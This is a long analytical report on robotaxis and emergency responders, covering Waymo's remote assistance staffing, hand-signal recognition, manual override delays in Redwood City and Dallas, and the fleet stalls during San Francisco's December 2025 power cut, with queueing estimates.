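### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time as of 17 February, when the company had 3,000 vehicles, or one assistant for every 43 cars. The fleet has since grown by about half, and Waymo told Markey that it would adjust its staffing as the number of requests changed.

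Cortese, the California state senator behind a bill on remote staff, says that each worker is "responsible for dozens of vehicles at a time" (quoted in Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance, *SB 1246*, 2026). Waymo does have dozens of cars for each remote assistant, but its assistants do not watch a set group of cars. They take requests from the whole fleet, like call centre staff, so the number of requests that arrive at once matters more than the number of cars per assistant.

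On an ordinary day, 70 people could be plenty. If each request takes 30 seconds, they can handle 8,400 an hour, or nearly three for every car. But suppose that in an emergency 150 cars need help at the same moment, and each takes five minutes because the assistant has to talk to somebody at the scene. Suppose also that half of the assistants on duty are in the United States and that all of these can deal with emergencies, which is a generous assumption. The first 35 cars would get help immediately, and the last ten would wait 20 minutes. Waymo's remote staff fell behind during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, when far more cars than usual requested help at once.

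### Coming in cold

A driver who reaches a fire has been watching the street for some time, and may have heard the siren two blocks back and noticed other cars turning round. A remote assistant sees none of this. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, argue that standard accounts of driving leave out this problem. Remote assistants have to work out what is happening before they can give useful advice. They also have poorer cues to work from, because they cannot feel the car move and may hear little or nothing of the street.

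Peng and colleagues call the effort of doing this again for each new vehicle a "context-switch cost". Assistants could instead follow a few cars continuously, but that is expensive. An expert interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) said that remote operation is only profitable if staff use their waiting time for other tasks. Companies therefore have a financial reason to use assistants who haven't been following a car before it needs help.

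In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when one person has to help several cars. The 23 participants, who had no experience of remote control, had two minutes to guide between one and four simulated cars through roadworks. In some rounds they chose from paths that the software suggested, and in others they placed a series of points or drew a path with the mouse.

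The participants missed more requests and left cars waiting longer as the number of cars rose. They rated their workload 5.5 out of 20 with one car and 9.5 with four. Their paths also strayed between 17 and 34 per cent further from the middle of the lane with two or more cars than with one. Choosing a suggested path worked best on almost every measure, and drawing one by hand worked worst.

Two smaller findings may matter more near an emergency. The participants hardly looked at the list of incoming requests, so they could easily have missed an urgent one. One participant asked for a way to make the cars reverse, which the system already offered. A trained assistant should know the controls better, but may still forget a rarely used one under pressure.

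The experiment probably exaggerates one problem, since Waymo's assistants are trained and appear to take one request at a time. It probably understates another because the simulation had no connection delay and involved roadworks, which are much easier to understand than a shooting. It also did not measure how long a person needs to understand an unfamiliar scene, which would be the most useful number for an ambulance service.

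Software could shorten that time. Peng and colleagues built a system that reads each car's short summary of its surroundings, rates from 0 to 10 how urgently the car needs a person, and writes a brief explanation for the remote assistant. In their tests, it responded in about 4.4 seconds. But the summary comes from the car's perception software, so if that software misses a strip of tape, the explanation will omit it too.

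### A safety layer or a hidden dependence

Waymo says remote assistance is an additional safeguard for a car that can already drive itself. In 2025 it had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its programme, and the auditors confirmed that it followed industry guidance and did not amount to remote driving. Remote help can be useful. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car from the traffic lane to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The student had already walked to the side of the road with minor injuries, so a person could judge that it was safe to move the car.

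Markey thinks the companies have hidden how much their cars rely on remote staff, so nobody outside the companies can tell. His office points out that many of the cars will pull over if they lose contact with these staff, which suggests that the cars need them. When he asked NHTSA to investigate, Markey (2026) accepted that remote assistants may be "an important redundancy mechanism", so he does not want companies to stop using them.

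The two sides mean different things by needing help. Aurora says that if nobody answers a request, the lorry should still be safe because it will carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. That deals well with the risk of a crash, but a car that has stopped in front of an ambulance may still need a person to get it out of the way, as the queue of Waymos at Sixth and Guadalupe did.

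Companies could settle much of this by publishing a few figures, with requests near emergency vehicles and scenes listed separately:

- the number of requests per thousand miles, and the share that the software resolved before anyone answered
- the time from request to movement, including the slowest 1 per cent
- the share of answers that later turned out to be wrong, and how many of those the software refused to follow
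- the largest number of requests waiting at once, and how many assistants were on duty at the time

If remote help is mainly an extra layer of safety, cars near emergencies should usually clear the road without an answer from a remote human, and waiting times should stay short when demand is high. If the cars have a hidden dependence on remote help, requests will be much more common near emergencies, and the longest waits will come when delays do the most harm. The average waiting time doesn't show which is true. If 990 requests take five seconds each and ten take ten minutes each, the average is 11 seconds, which is still "a matter of seconds", even if all ten slow requests came from cars in front of ambulances.

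The evidence so far favours Waymo's position on routine driving, since a fleet that covers four million miles a week with 70 assistants on duty cannot need constant guidance. The evidence on driving near emergencies leans towards Markey's position, but it consists of a few incidents that became known because something had gone wrong.

### Why an emergency is the hardest case

A remote assistant who connects to a car at an emergency scene sees only what the car's cameras show. A fire engine beside the car can hide the crew working behind it, and smoke can block the rest of the view. The cameras also can't show what is round the corner, where the incident commander may have sent the next three ambulances.

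Orders are also hard to understand remotely. A police officer may be shouting over sirens and engines to an assistant who has never seen the street and does not know which way "back towards Sixth" is. Hand signals can be out of the frame or too small to make out. The assistant also has to decide whether the person giving orders has the authority to do so, when a reflective jacket may be the only part of the uniform they can see.

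Even a remote assistant who understands the order may not be able to carry it out, because clearing the way for an ambulance can mean crossing a solid line or going the wrong way up a one-way street. May Mobility's assistants can approve a proposal for the vehicle to depart from its usual driving behaviour, but the company did not say whether they can approve breaking a traffic rule on police orders.

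German law, as Shi and colleagues describe it, requires a level 4 vehicle to be able to bring itself to a minimal risk condition whenever continuing would break the traffic code, and to notify its "technical supervisor", a remote assistant. The supervisor can then approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes or suggest another. The vehicle must still check the manoeuvre and not carry it out if it would put anyone at risk. This gives a person a way to get the vehicle moving again, but only after it has stopped, possibly in front of an ambulance.

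Mutzenich and colleagues mention a more direct approach from United Nations discussions of remote driving, in which remote staff could order a car to override the rules of the road if a police officer had told it to move. That would remove the legal obstacle, but the officer would still have to reach the remote staff, and the software would still have to find a path it accepted as safe.

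## Taking orders from responders at the scene

A responder who finds a driverless car in the way can wave it on, shout at it, talk to the company through the car, phone the company, drive the car manually, or push or tow it. These options are listed roughly from quickest to slowest, and the later ones mostly need more knowledge or equipment.

| Method | Time | What the responder needs |
|---|---|---|
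| Hand signal | Seconds, if the car responds | Ordinary traffic signals |
| Spoken order | Seconds, if the car responds | Nothing |
| Voice link in the car | From under a minute to several minutes | To know which button to press, and to reach inside |
| Telephone line | Depends on how soon staff answer | A phone, the number, and the car's licence plate or location |
| Manual override | 90 seconds in Austin, three and a half minutes in Dallas, about 30 minutes near Redwood City | The company's authorisation, and a seat behind the wheel |
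| Pushing or towing | However long a suitable vehicle takes to arrive | A flatbed lorry, or a willingness to damage the car |

Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) explains most of these steps for the company's Jaguar cars. Under its procedures, a responder can stop a car much more easily than move one. Opening any door keeps the car from driving itself until the door is shut again. But the gear selector, parking brake and power button do not work while the automated driving system is on, and only Waymo's staff can authorise manual mode. A responder asks them for it by pressing a button on the steering wheel or calling a hotline.

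Responders can reach the hotline by using a phone to scan the code on a label beside either wing mirror. Waymo asks callers for their name and agency, the car's number and licence plate, and its location. How long the call takes depends mostly on the company. California now requires companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds, according to Zhou's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (2026). Senator Dave Cortese's office wrote in *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* that responders reportedly waited up to 53 minutes during San Francisco's power cut.

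The Jaguar is awkward to tow because it should travel on a flatbed, with its key inside and its electrical system on. If responders cannot reach Waymo in an emergency, the guide says they may use any "appropriate means" to clear the road, but warns that this will probably damage the sensors.

### How software reads a hand signal

To follow a hand signal, software has to find the person in charge, work out the position of their hands and decide what the movement means. *Authorized Traffic Controller Hand Gesture Recognition for Situation-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Mishra, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that does this from ordinary video.

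The system first identifies the traffic controllers among the people in view, so that the car does not obey a pedestrian waving to a friend. It then fits a three-dimensional model to each of the controller's hands, because the palm and the back of the hand can mean different things and gloves hide the details that tell them apart. One neural network compares two video frames and classifies the change between them as one of six signals. Another uses a single frame to detect signals that involve little movement, such as a raised palm.

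The system classified 96.7 per cent of frames correctly. Its accuracy ranged from 99.3 per cent for a stop signal seen from the front to 94.2 per cent for one of the turning signals. Most errors came at the start or end of a movement, and the system got every complete gesture right.

Tandon and colleagues cite this study as evidence that software can interpret a gesture in about 0.6 seconds, which is the time between the two frames. The computation took 0.43 seconds on a small onboard computer and could run during that interval. A car travelling at 30 mph covers about eight metres in 0.6 seconds, so such a system would be fast enough for most street scenes.

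The test video lasted 24 and a half minutes, which at 24 frames a second comes to almost exactly the number of frames that contained a signal. The video therefore seems to have shown people directing traffic almost throughout, so the accuracy figure can't show how often the software would detect an order that nobody had given. Mishra and colleagues illustrated the search for the right person with images from websites, but reported no error rate for it. Their system also accepted a roadside mannequin as a traffic controller. They considered this correct, because some mannequins do direct traffic, but it suggests that somebody could easily fool the software.

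The six signals are two kinds of stop and four directions of movement. There is no signal for reversing, turning round or mounting the kerb, which responders often need a driver to do. Tandon and colleagues add that nobody knows how well such systems work in smoke or bad weather, or when an officer is partly hidden.

### From the test track to the street

Waymo (2024) announced that the auditor TÜV SÜD had reviewed its work with responders and found it consistent with the industry's guidelines. The reviewers took part in closed-course tests and confirmed that the car could recognise officers' instructions and handle active accident scenes. Waymo did not say in the announcement how many signals the car was given or how many it followed.

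Police in Austin have a much less favourable view. Lieutenant William White told the city council in April 2026 that his department had seen driverless cars struggle with human traffic control since July 2023. The cars were "complying more with traffic signals than they are with the officers", he said, according to The Austin Chronicle. City officials described the same problem at road closures and large events. The council also heard that, after the shooting that March, a queue of Waymos ignored hand signals for several minutes.

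These accounts are compatible, because a car can follow a clear signal from one officer on a test course and still fail at 2 a.m. with several people waving at once. White was also describing driverless cars in general, while TÜV SÜD reviewed only Waymo's. But in November 2026, almost two years after the review, Waymo recalled its cars over their response to people directing traffic by hand, which is strong evidence that the review had not settled whether the cars could reliably follow hand signals.

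Engineers have some reason to make a car favour the traffic light over a person's directions. A car that wrongly detects an order to stop usually loses a few seconds, but one that wrongly detects an order to go through a red light may drive into crossing traffic. It therefore makes sense to require more certainty before the car obeys an order to go. The disadvantage is that responders trying to clear a street mostly need cars to go.

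Spoken orders are even less reliable. Waymo's guide lists no voice commands for the car itself. In 2026, a Waymo carrying a passenger on Highway 101 drove through the cones around a construction zone and sped up. The passenger said in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* that a highway patrol car chased it, with someone shouting "Stop Waymo". The car kept going and later took an exit.

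Researchers have built models that match an instruction such as "follow behind the red car" to the objects around a vehicle and plan a path accordingly. Tandon and colleagues warn that these models were developed in simulations or restricted settings, and that real instructions can be incomplete or contradictory. For example, an officer may shout "Back up!" without saying how far, while another officer behind the car shouts "Stop!"

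### The grass fire near Redwood City

Some orders are difficult because they require a car to do something its software normally forbids. Just before 5 p.m. on 30 August 2025, a burning car started a grass fire beside Interstate 280 near Redwood City, California. The flames jumped the freeway, and the highway patrol closed it in both directions. Officers then sent stranded southbound drivers back the wrong way to the nearest exit.

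One of the stranded cars was a Waymo with a passenger in the back. It first tried to keep going south, The Almanac reported. Another driver filmed it reversing along the shoulder after the cars ahead had turned around. A remote Waymo employee called 911 and said "our car is not able to turn around", according to a recording quoted in The Verge's *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters*. The employee wanted officers to drive the car away and find transport for the passenger.

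A highway patrol officer called Waymo, got permission to take the wheel, and drove the car the wrong way off the freeway to a car park. This took about 30 minutes, according to Senator Dave Cortese's office, which was promoting a bill on driverless cars at the time. The office did not say when the 30 minutes began, so they may include time the officer spent on the fire or waiting for a clear road.

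Better gesture recognition might not have been enough. Driving the wrong way on a freeway is one of the most dangerous things a car can do, and a company would be reckless to let its software do it just because a camera detected someone waving. In this case the officers had closed the road, which made the manoeuvre reasonably safe, and the human drivers understood this at once. Waymo's staff also knew what the officers wanted but still could not get the car to do it. Manual override was the right solution for an order like this, but it came far too slowly for a car close to a spreading fire.

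### Three and a half minutes in Dallas

On 28 May 2026 a gas explosion destroyed an apartment building in the Oak Cliff district of Dallas, killing three people and putting five in hospital. Deputy Constable Jonathan Banda, one of the first officers to respond, was on his way there when he found an empty Waymo sideways across the street.

FOX 4, a Dallas television station, obtained Banda's body camera video and published it on 4 June in a report by DeLatte (2026), *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*. KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026) verified the video and described the sequence:

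1. Banda repeatedly told the car to "go forward", and reached in to grab the steering wheel.
2. The car connected to an assistant. Banda explained that there was a fire round the corner and asked for the car to move.
3. The assistant replied "One second". More than 30 seconds later, the assistant said that the system seemed to have a problem.
4. Banda offered to drive the car himself. The assistant said he would first need Banda's agency and badge number.
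5. Banda protested, then got in and drove the car out of the way.

The exchange took about three and a half minutes. Much of that time passed while Banda tried to direct the car, got through to a person and waited for a remote fix that did not work. The request for a badge number came near the end, so dropping the identity check would have saved only part of the time.

Banda had reached the assistant by pressing the button for passenger support, according to the version of FOX 4's report on FOX 10 Phoenix. Waymo's guide tells responders to use the buttons on the steering wheel and says that ordinary remote assistants transfer responders to a specialist team. Using the passenger button may therefore have added a step, though it was an understandable choice for an officer hurrying to an explosion.

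Waymo said the car was making a three-point turn to leave the area and had paused to let other traffic pass. It also said "the street remained clear" during the conversation and other vehicles got by. Banda said another fire engine was coming down the street with hoses just as the assistant released the car. Neither account shows that the engine had to stop, and both could be accurate, since a gap wide enough for a car may be too narrow for a fire engine.

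The delay probably did not affect the outcome much. A fire crew had reached the building before it exploded, because someone had already reported the gas leak. Banda said in FOX 4's *Dallas apartment explosion* that firefighters "couldn't do much" until the gas company shut off the supply. A delay of three and a half minutes could have mattered a great deal at a house fire with people trapped upstairs.

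### Whose orders should a car obey?

If a car obeys anyone who waves or shouts, a thief can send it down an alley or a prankster can send it into a closed road. If staff release the controls to anyone who asks, someone can steal the car with a passenger inside. But checking who is giving the order can delay a real responder who has very little time.

A rough calculation shows when a check is worth the delay. Suppose that a share f of orders come from impostors, that the check catches a share c of them, and that obeying an impostor causes average harm H. The check delays each genuine responder by t minutes, and each lost minute causes harm v. Checking is then worthwhile when

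c × f × H > (1 − f) × t × v

Suppose the check catches every impostor but takes one minute, and each lost minute causes 0.001 deaths on average, the illustrative rate used earlier for a blocked emergency call. If the order is for an empty car to roll forward one length at walking pace, obeying an impostor might cause a death one time in 10,000, so checking would be worthwhile only if more than nine in ten orders were false. If the order is to hand over a car with a passenger aboard, obeying an impostor might cause a death one time in 20, so checking would be worthwhile if more than about one order in 50 were false.

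A badge number is also a weak check, because anyone can recite one and verifying it with the agency takes even longer. If asking for the number catches only one impostor in ten, the threshold for the occupied car rises from one false order in 50 to one in six. The number is more useful as a record of who took the car, which the assistant can collect after the road is clear. Waymo's guide says responders should provide identification "if requested", so its staff already seem to have some discretion.

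There are several ways to make the check faster or more reliable:

- **Let the software estimate authority.** Tandon and colleagues suggest that a car estimate both what a gesture means and whether the person has the right to give it. This could work within a second and needs nothing from the responder. But uniforms vary, plain-clothes officers have none, and anyone can buy a reflective jacket.
- **Ask the dispatcher.** Emergency dispatchers usually know which crews they have sent to an address. A company could get that list when an incident begins, so that its staff would expect a call from those crews. It would not cover an officer who came across the scene by chance.
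- **Issue a key or code.** Fire crews could carry a device that releases any robotaxi, much as many already carry keys for lifts. This would be the fastest form of manual override and would work without a phone signal. But a stolen or copied key could open a whole fleet, so the company would need to be able to cancel it quickly.
- **Release first and check afterwards.** Staff could hand over an empty car at once and rely on its cameras to record who took it. This would have suited Dallas well. It is much riskier when there is a passenger, who could be in danger before anyone noticed the mistake.

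Companies could vary how carefully they check who is giving an order depending on what the order is. A car could stop for almost anyone, move a short distance for someone who looks like a responder, and let someone drive it after a quick check, or with no check if the car is empty. Waymo's procedures already let anyone hold a car in place by opening a door.

American regulators were already debating whether police should be able to disable driverless cars when California still required a human behind the wheel, according to the NZ Herald. Cortese's bill, SB 1246, which the state's legislature passed in 2026, calls for cars that can be disabled manually or remotely at a responder's request, and for a company contact at the scene. Disabling a car would help when it is driving towards a hose or a firefighter, but not when it has already stopped in front of an ambulance.

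### Training, and the complaint about roadside assistance

Waymo wrote its first guide for responders in 2018, before it launched its taxi service. It had trained more than 15,000 people from over 75 agencies by December 2024. By mid-2026, Waymo put the total at more than 35,000 people from over 150 agencies. It has also launched a free online course with GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices.

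Police departments also write their own material. A 2024 bulletin from the Culver City Police Department in California repeats Waymo's hotline number and its steps for switching off the automated driving system. San Antonio has given its police and firefighters quick-reference guidance, but Dallas was still working out its procedures in March 2026, according to The Texas Tribune's *Questions about self-driving cars amplify after one blocked an ambulance* (2026). Waymo had begun deploying cars in Dallas only the week before the Austin shooting.

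Since the end of May, Texas has required a company to submit a plan for how responders should interact with its vehicles before it can carry passengers. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the state's new rules to cases of robotaxis blocking responders. Such a plan is useful only if the officer who reaches the car knows its contents. Waymo publishes separate guides for its Jaguar and its newer Ojai, and directs responders in California to another version. Every other company has its own controls and telephone number. A common button in the same place on every robotaxi would probably save more time than another hour of training.

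Training probably helped the Austin officer who moved a car on the night of the shooting, but training police will not make a car follow hand signals.

The wider objection is that companies are using public employees as free labour, and officials have objected to becoming a roadside assistance service. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* found at least six cases in which responders had to take control of a Waymo and move it out of traffic during an emergency. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, complained in testimony quoted by Futurism that responders "are having to be the ones to physically move" the cars. She also told federal regulators she was seeing "backsliding" in the cars' behaviour, according to WIRED.

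Waymo replies that it has its own roadside crews and that responders seldom need to move a car. In a filing with California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) said it knew of only two cars that responders had moved during the December 2025 power cut, and that most of the stuck cars later drove on by themselves. The count is plausible, because responders normally need Waymo's permission to drive a car. But it doesn't include the time responders spent waving at cars, waiting on the phone or finding another route.

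Some road safety advocates see manual override as progress. Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs the Texas group Farm & City, pointed out after the Austin shooting that a system for letting an officer move the car "didn't exist four years ago". When a car is blocking an ambulance, the officer beside it is often the best person to move it, since the company's roadside crew may be ten minutes away. The complaint about free labour is strongest when the move isn't urgent, and a company could answer it by paying for officers' time or sending its own staff sooner.

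Manual override also requires controls that a person can use. Zoox's robotaxis have no steering wheel or pedals, so an officer who gets permission to move one cannot climb in and drive it away.

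## Clearing an area and coping when many vehicles fail at once

An officer with the company's permission can drive one stalled robotaxi out of the way. That helps much less when dozens stop together, because the responders, the company's phone line and its remote assistants are all overloaded. The best-documented case of many stopping together is from 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco.

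### The San Francisco power cut

Traffic lights went dark across the affected area. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns. Sometimes, though, the software sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that the car can go, and the car waits for the answer. At a hearing recorded in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026), Waymo's lawyer said the company had introduced these requests in its early days, when it preferred to err on the side of asking, and that the approach had worked in smaller power cuts.

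The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But they sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up. Fortune (2025) described videos of cars stopping abruptly with their hazard lights on, some in the middle of junctions.

Two filings with the commission give the fullest account of the day, one by Waymo and the other SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) includes the mayor's text messages to Waymo, which add some detail about the evening.

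| Time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | Some signals are already dark, but Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo in the way and have to move it | SFMTA |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal | Waymo |
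| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for Natoma and Seventh streets, and a disabled Waymo stops it on the way | SFMTA |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff first call Waymo about the ambulance | SFMTA |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city tells companies to avoid the area | SFMTA |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car that is fully blocking Grant Avenue | SFMTA |
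| 5:46 p.m. | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about the blocked fire engine | Mass Transit |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold about Grant Avenue | SFMTA |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides, and city staff call again about the ambulance | Waymo, SFMTA |
| 8:24 p.m. | Mawakana texts the mayor that "all locations are clear" | Mass Transit |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. On Grant Avenue, the first crew reached the fire within four minutes, but the Waymo blocked a unit coming to join them.

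Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called Waymo's line for responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Dispatchers also had 3,978 emergency calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785. The fire department had 58 per cent more calls than usual.

The phone line had already failed on the afternoon of 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. The company therefore had six months' warning that the line could fail in a large incident.

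### Counting the stops

Waymo told the commission that 829 of its vehicles spent some time between noon and 11 p.m. in the area affected by the power cut, and that they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, or nearly two per vehicle. Many accounts, including those of SFCTA and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), report this count of stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, correctly says that vehicles stalled over 1,500 times.

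The commission defines such a stop as one where the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo pointed out that it can't always tell from its data whether the help was necessary, and that some of the cars were stuck in traffic. The total therefore overstates how often the software couldn't handle dark traffic signals. It also counts a two-minute wait the same as blocking an ambulance for 40 minutes.

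More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, including some parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo counted 62 retrievals, while SFCTA says there were at least 63.

SFMTA found at least four incidents in which responders recorded having moved a driverless vehicle, while Waymo knew of two. SFMTA's count is probably more accurate, though it may still be too low.

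SFMTA found 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. About a fifth of the reports mentioned emergency services. In seven incidents, Waymos blocked the city's public transport vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes. Reports peaked from 6 to 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. Its cars were still on the road because they had to find somewhere to park or drive back past the same dark signals.

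At the January hearing, Waymo's lawyer argued that even the number of stops was a trade secret, because someone could combine it with a map of the dark traffic signals to work out how heavily the company used its fleet. Waymo published the number three weeks later, but not where each stop happened or how long it lasted. The city would need those details to find out how many stops were near fire stations or hospitals.

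### Why many cars stop together

Ordinary breakdowns are mostly independent. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling in any given hour. On average, one car will stall per hour, and the chance that ten or more stall in the same hour is about one in nine million. Suppose instead that a single fault, which also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring each hour, stops every car. The average is still one stalled car per hour, but about once every six weeks all 1,000 stall at once. A company can therefore report a low average rate of stalls and still be at risk of its whole fleet stalling together.

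The December failures shared a cause, a software rule that required every Waymo to ask for confirmation when it was uncertain. The power cut led hundreds of the cars to ask at about the same time, and they all had to wait for the same small group of people. Human drivers also hesitate at dark signals, but they don't have to wait for someone else's confirmation. Tesla's representative told the commission that its ride service, which had a driver in every car, continued without interruption.

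Mobile network problems can also stop many vehicles at once. On 11 August 2023, the day after California approved Cruise's expansion, about ten Cruise cars stopped in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach. Cruise said a large festival had overloaded the wireless network and delayed its contact with the cars. Outside the United States, Baidu's robotaxis reportedly stopped across Wuhan in 2026.

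Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that if a power cut also took down wireless communications, cars that needed remote help could not get it. Waymo's account suggests that in December its cars could still contact the company but had to wait too long for an answer. A major earthquake could easily be worse, because it might damage roads, power lines and phone masts together.

Smith also noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. When this happens, the order in which assistants help the cars matters. If five Waymos are queuing behind a sixth, helping any of the five achieves nothing until the sixth has moved. A system that handles each request separately may assign its scarce staff to cars that are still blocked.

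### How a backlog grows

If all of Waymo's roughly 70 remote assistants were available and each request took 30 seconds, they could answer about 140 requests a minute. The full availability and the 30 seconds are illustrative assumptions.

Call centres estimate waiting times with a formula called Erlang C, which Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies to remote staff for driverless cars. The chance that a request has to wait is

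P = W / (S + W)

where W = (A^N / N!) × N / (N − A), and S is the sum of A^k / k! for every whole number k from 0 to N − 1. N is the number of assistants, and A is the average number that the requests would keep busy. At 100 requests a minute and half a minute each, A is 50.

| Requests per minute | Share that have to wait | Average wait for those that do |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 1 in 200 | 1.5 seconds |
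| 130 | About 44 per cent | 6 seconds |
| 200 | Soon, all of them | Keeps growing, to almost 9 minutes after 20 minutes |

Waiting times give very little warning before the system fails. At 130 requests a minute, the assistants are busy 93 per cent of the time, yet a car that has to wait still gets an answer within seconds. At 200 a minute, A is 100, which is more than the number of assistants, so the queue never settles and the formula no longer applies. The backlog grows by 60 requests a minute and reaches 1,200 after 20 minutes. A car that joins the queue then waits about 8.6 minutes (1,200 / 140).

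Even if demand then drops back to 100 a minute, the assistants can reduce the backlog by only 40 a minute, so they need another half hour to recover from a 20-minute surge.

The calculation overstates the backlog, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't normally reach another junction and send a second request. The backlog therefore can't grow much beyond the number of cars in the area. Suppose that 800 cars each drive for three minutes before they need help. The team can answer each car once every 5.7 minutes on average, so each car drives for three minutes and then waits for 2.7. The queue stops growing because nearly half of the cars are stationary and aren't sending new requests.

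This estimate may be too optimistic in other ways. Assistants were also helping cars in other cities, and questions about a blacked-out street full of stalled traffic may take longer than 30 seconds to answer. If each took a minute, capacity would halve to 70 a minute, and even 100 requests a minute would create a growing backlog.

### Ways to shorten the queue

More staff would help, but a company can't add them quickly. At 200 requests a minute, it would need over 100 assistants just to keep up, and about 110 to keep most waits to a few seconds. The extra 40 assistants would have little to do on a normal day, and they would need training long before the emergency. Waymo says it adjusts its staffing to demand, but in December it did not do so fast enough.

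No realistic number of remote staff could help every car at once. Goodall estimates that about 19,000 staff could support all driving in the United States if each car needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. But Boston alone has about 147,000 vehicles on the road at an average moment. If they all needed help at once, the entire national staff could help only 13 per cent of them at a time.

A company can also make its cars request help less often. Halving the requests would cut demand from 200 a minute to 100 and almost eliminate waiting. This costs much less than hiring and works immediately. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued after the power cut that the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without the extra check. But the check presumably catches some mistakes, and a mistake at a dark junction can cause a serious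 crash. This approach also works only for situations that engineers have anticipated, so software that can cross a dark junction without help may still need it when a wall has collapsed.

Parking the cars early reduces every kind of request, including those nobody foresaw. If the company parks half the fleet ten minutes into the surge, the backlog is only 600 requests and takes 15 minutes to clear instead of 30. But passengers lose their rides, and the cars need legal spaces in a crowded city. Companies will also sometimes park their fleets for an emergency that turns out to be minor.

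Sending every car back to the depot at once can create a new jam. In a widely shared video from 20 December, the narrator described "absolute mayhem" outside Waymo's depot at 14th and Folsom streets. Waymo says it told its cars to pull over and then brought them back in waves, which spreads out the traffic and the requests for help. A staged return works best when the cars are already parked out of the way.

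Field crews are slower than any of these, but they can move a car that has lost power or contact with the company. If 20 crews each took half an hour per car, they would need more than an hour and a half to retrieve 63 cars. They would also have to drive through the gridlock.

The best combination is probably to eliminate predictable questions in advance and park cars early when requests start to rise. However long the queue is, a company should also respond first to cars that are blocking emergency vehicles, which takes almost no extra effort if it knows which cars they are. Smith has seen inadequate systems across the industry for sorting and assigning requests, and thinks they can make delays much worse than a staff shortage alone would.

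Waymo had reasons to stop taking passengers earlier. Traffic signals were dark by noon, its facilities had lost power by 3 p.m., and requests were well above normal by 5 p.m., but it kept taking passengers for almost another hour. That timeline fits the view of safety engineer Philip Koopman, who told Fortune that the failure was more in managing the operation than in the software.

### What Waymo changed

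Waymo apologised at a city hearing on 2 March 2026. One of its managers, Sam Cooper, accepted "full responsibility for the communication gaps that occurred that evening". The company had already made two changes aimed at the queue, according to its January filing. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that staff can respond sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces how many requests they send.

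SFCTA lists further changes, including more training for staff who answer the responder line and a system for prioritizing problems. But Waymo would not tell the supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, or when it would have the capacity to respond faster. Without that information, nobody outside the company can judge whether the changes would be enough in another power cut.

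Waymo told the commission that the episode raised no safety or reliability issues for it to address in its new rules. The city disagreed and asked for compulsory emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and for joint exercises to test them. The engineering professor Missy Cummings and Koopman also want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The case for this is strong because a fault in 800 cars is much harder for a fire department to handle than the same fault in eight.

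The next large failure had a different cause. More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and dozens of Waymos got stuck in the traffic afterwards, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). A long line blocked Edie Road, an important connecting road in the Presidio, a large park near the Golden Gate Bridge. The Next Web (2026) reported that Waymo blamed heavy congestion and unplanned road closures. Some cars ran out of battery while idling, and crews had to tow them. Nobody was hurt.

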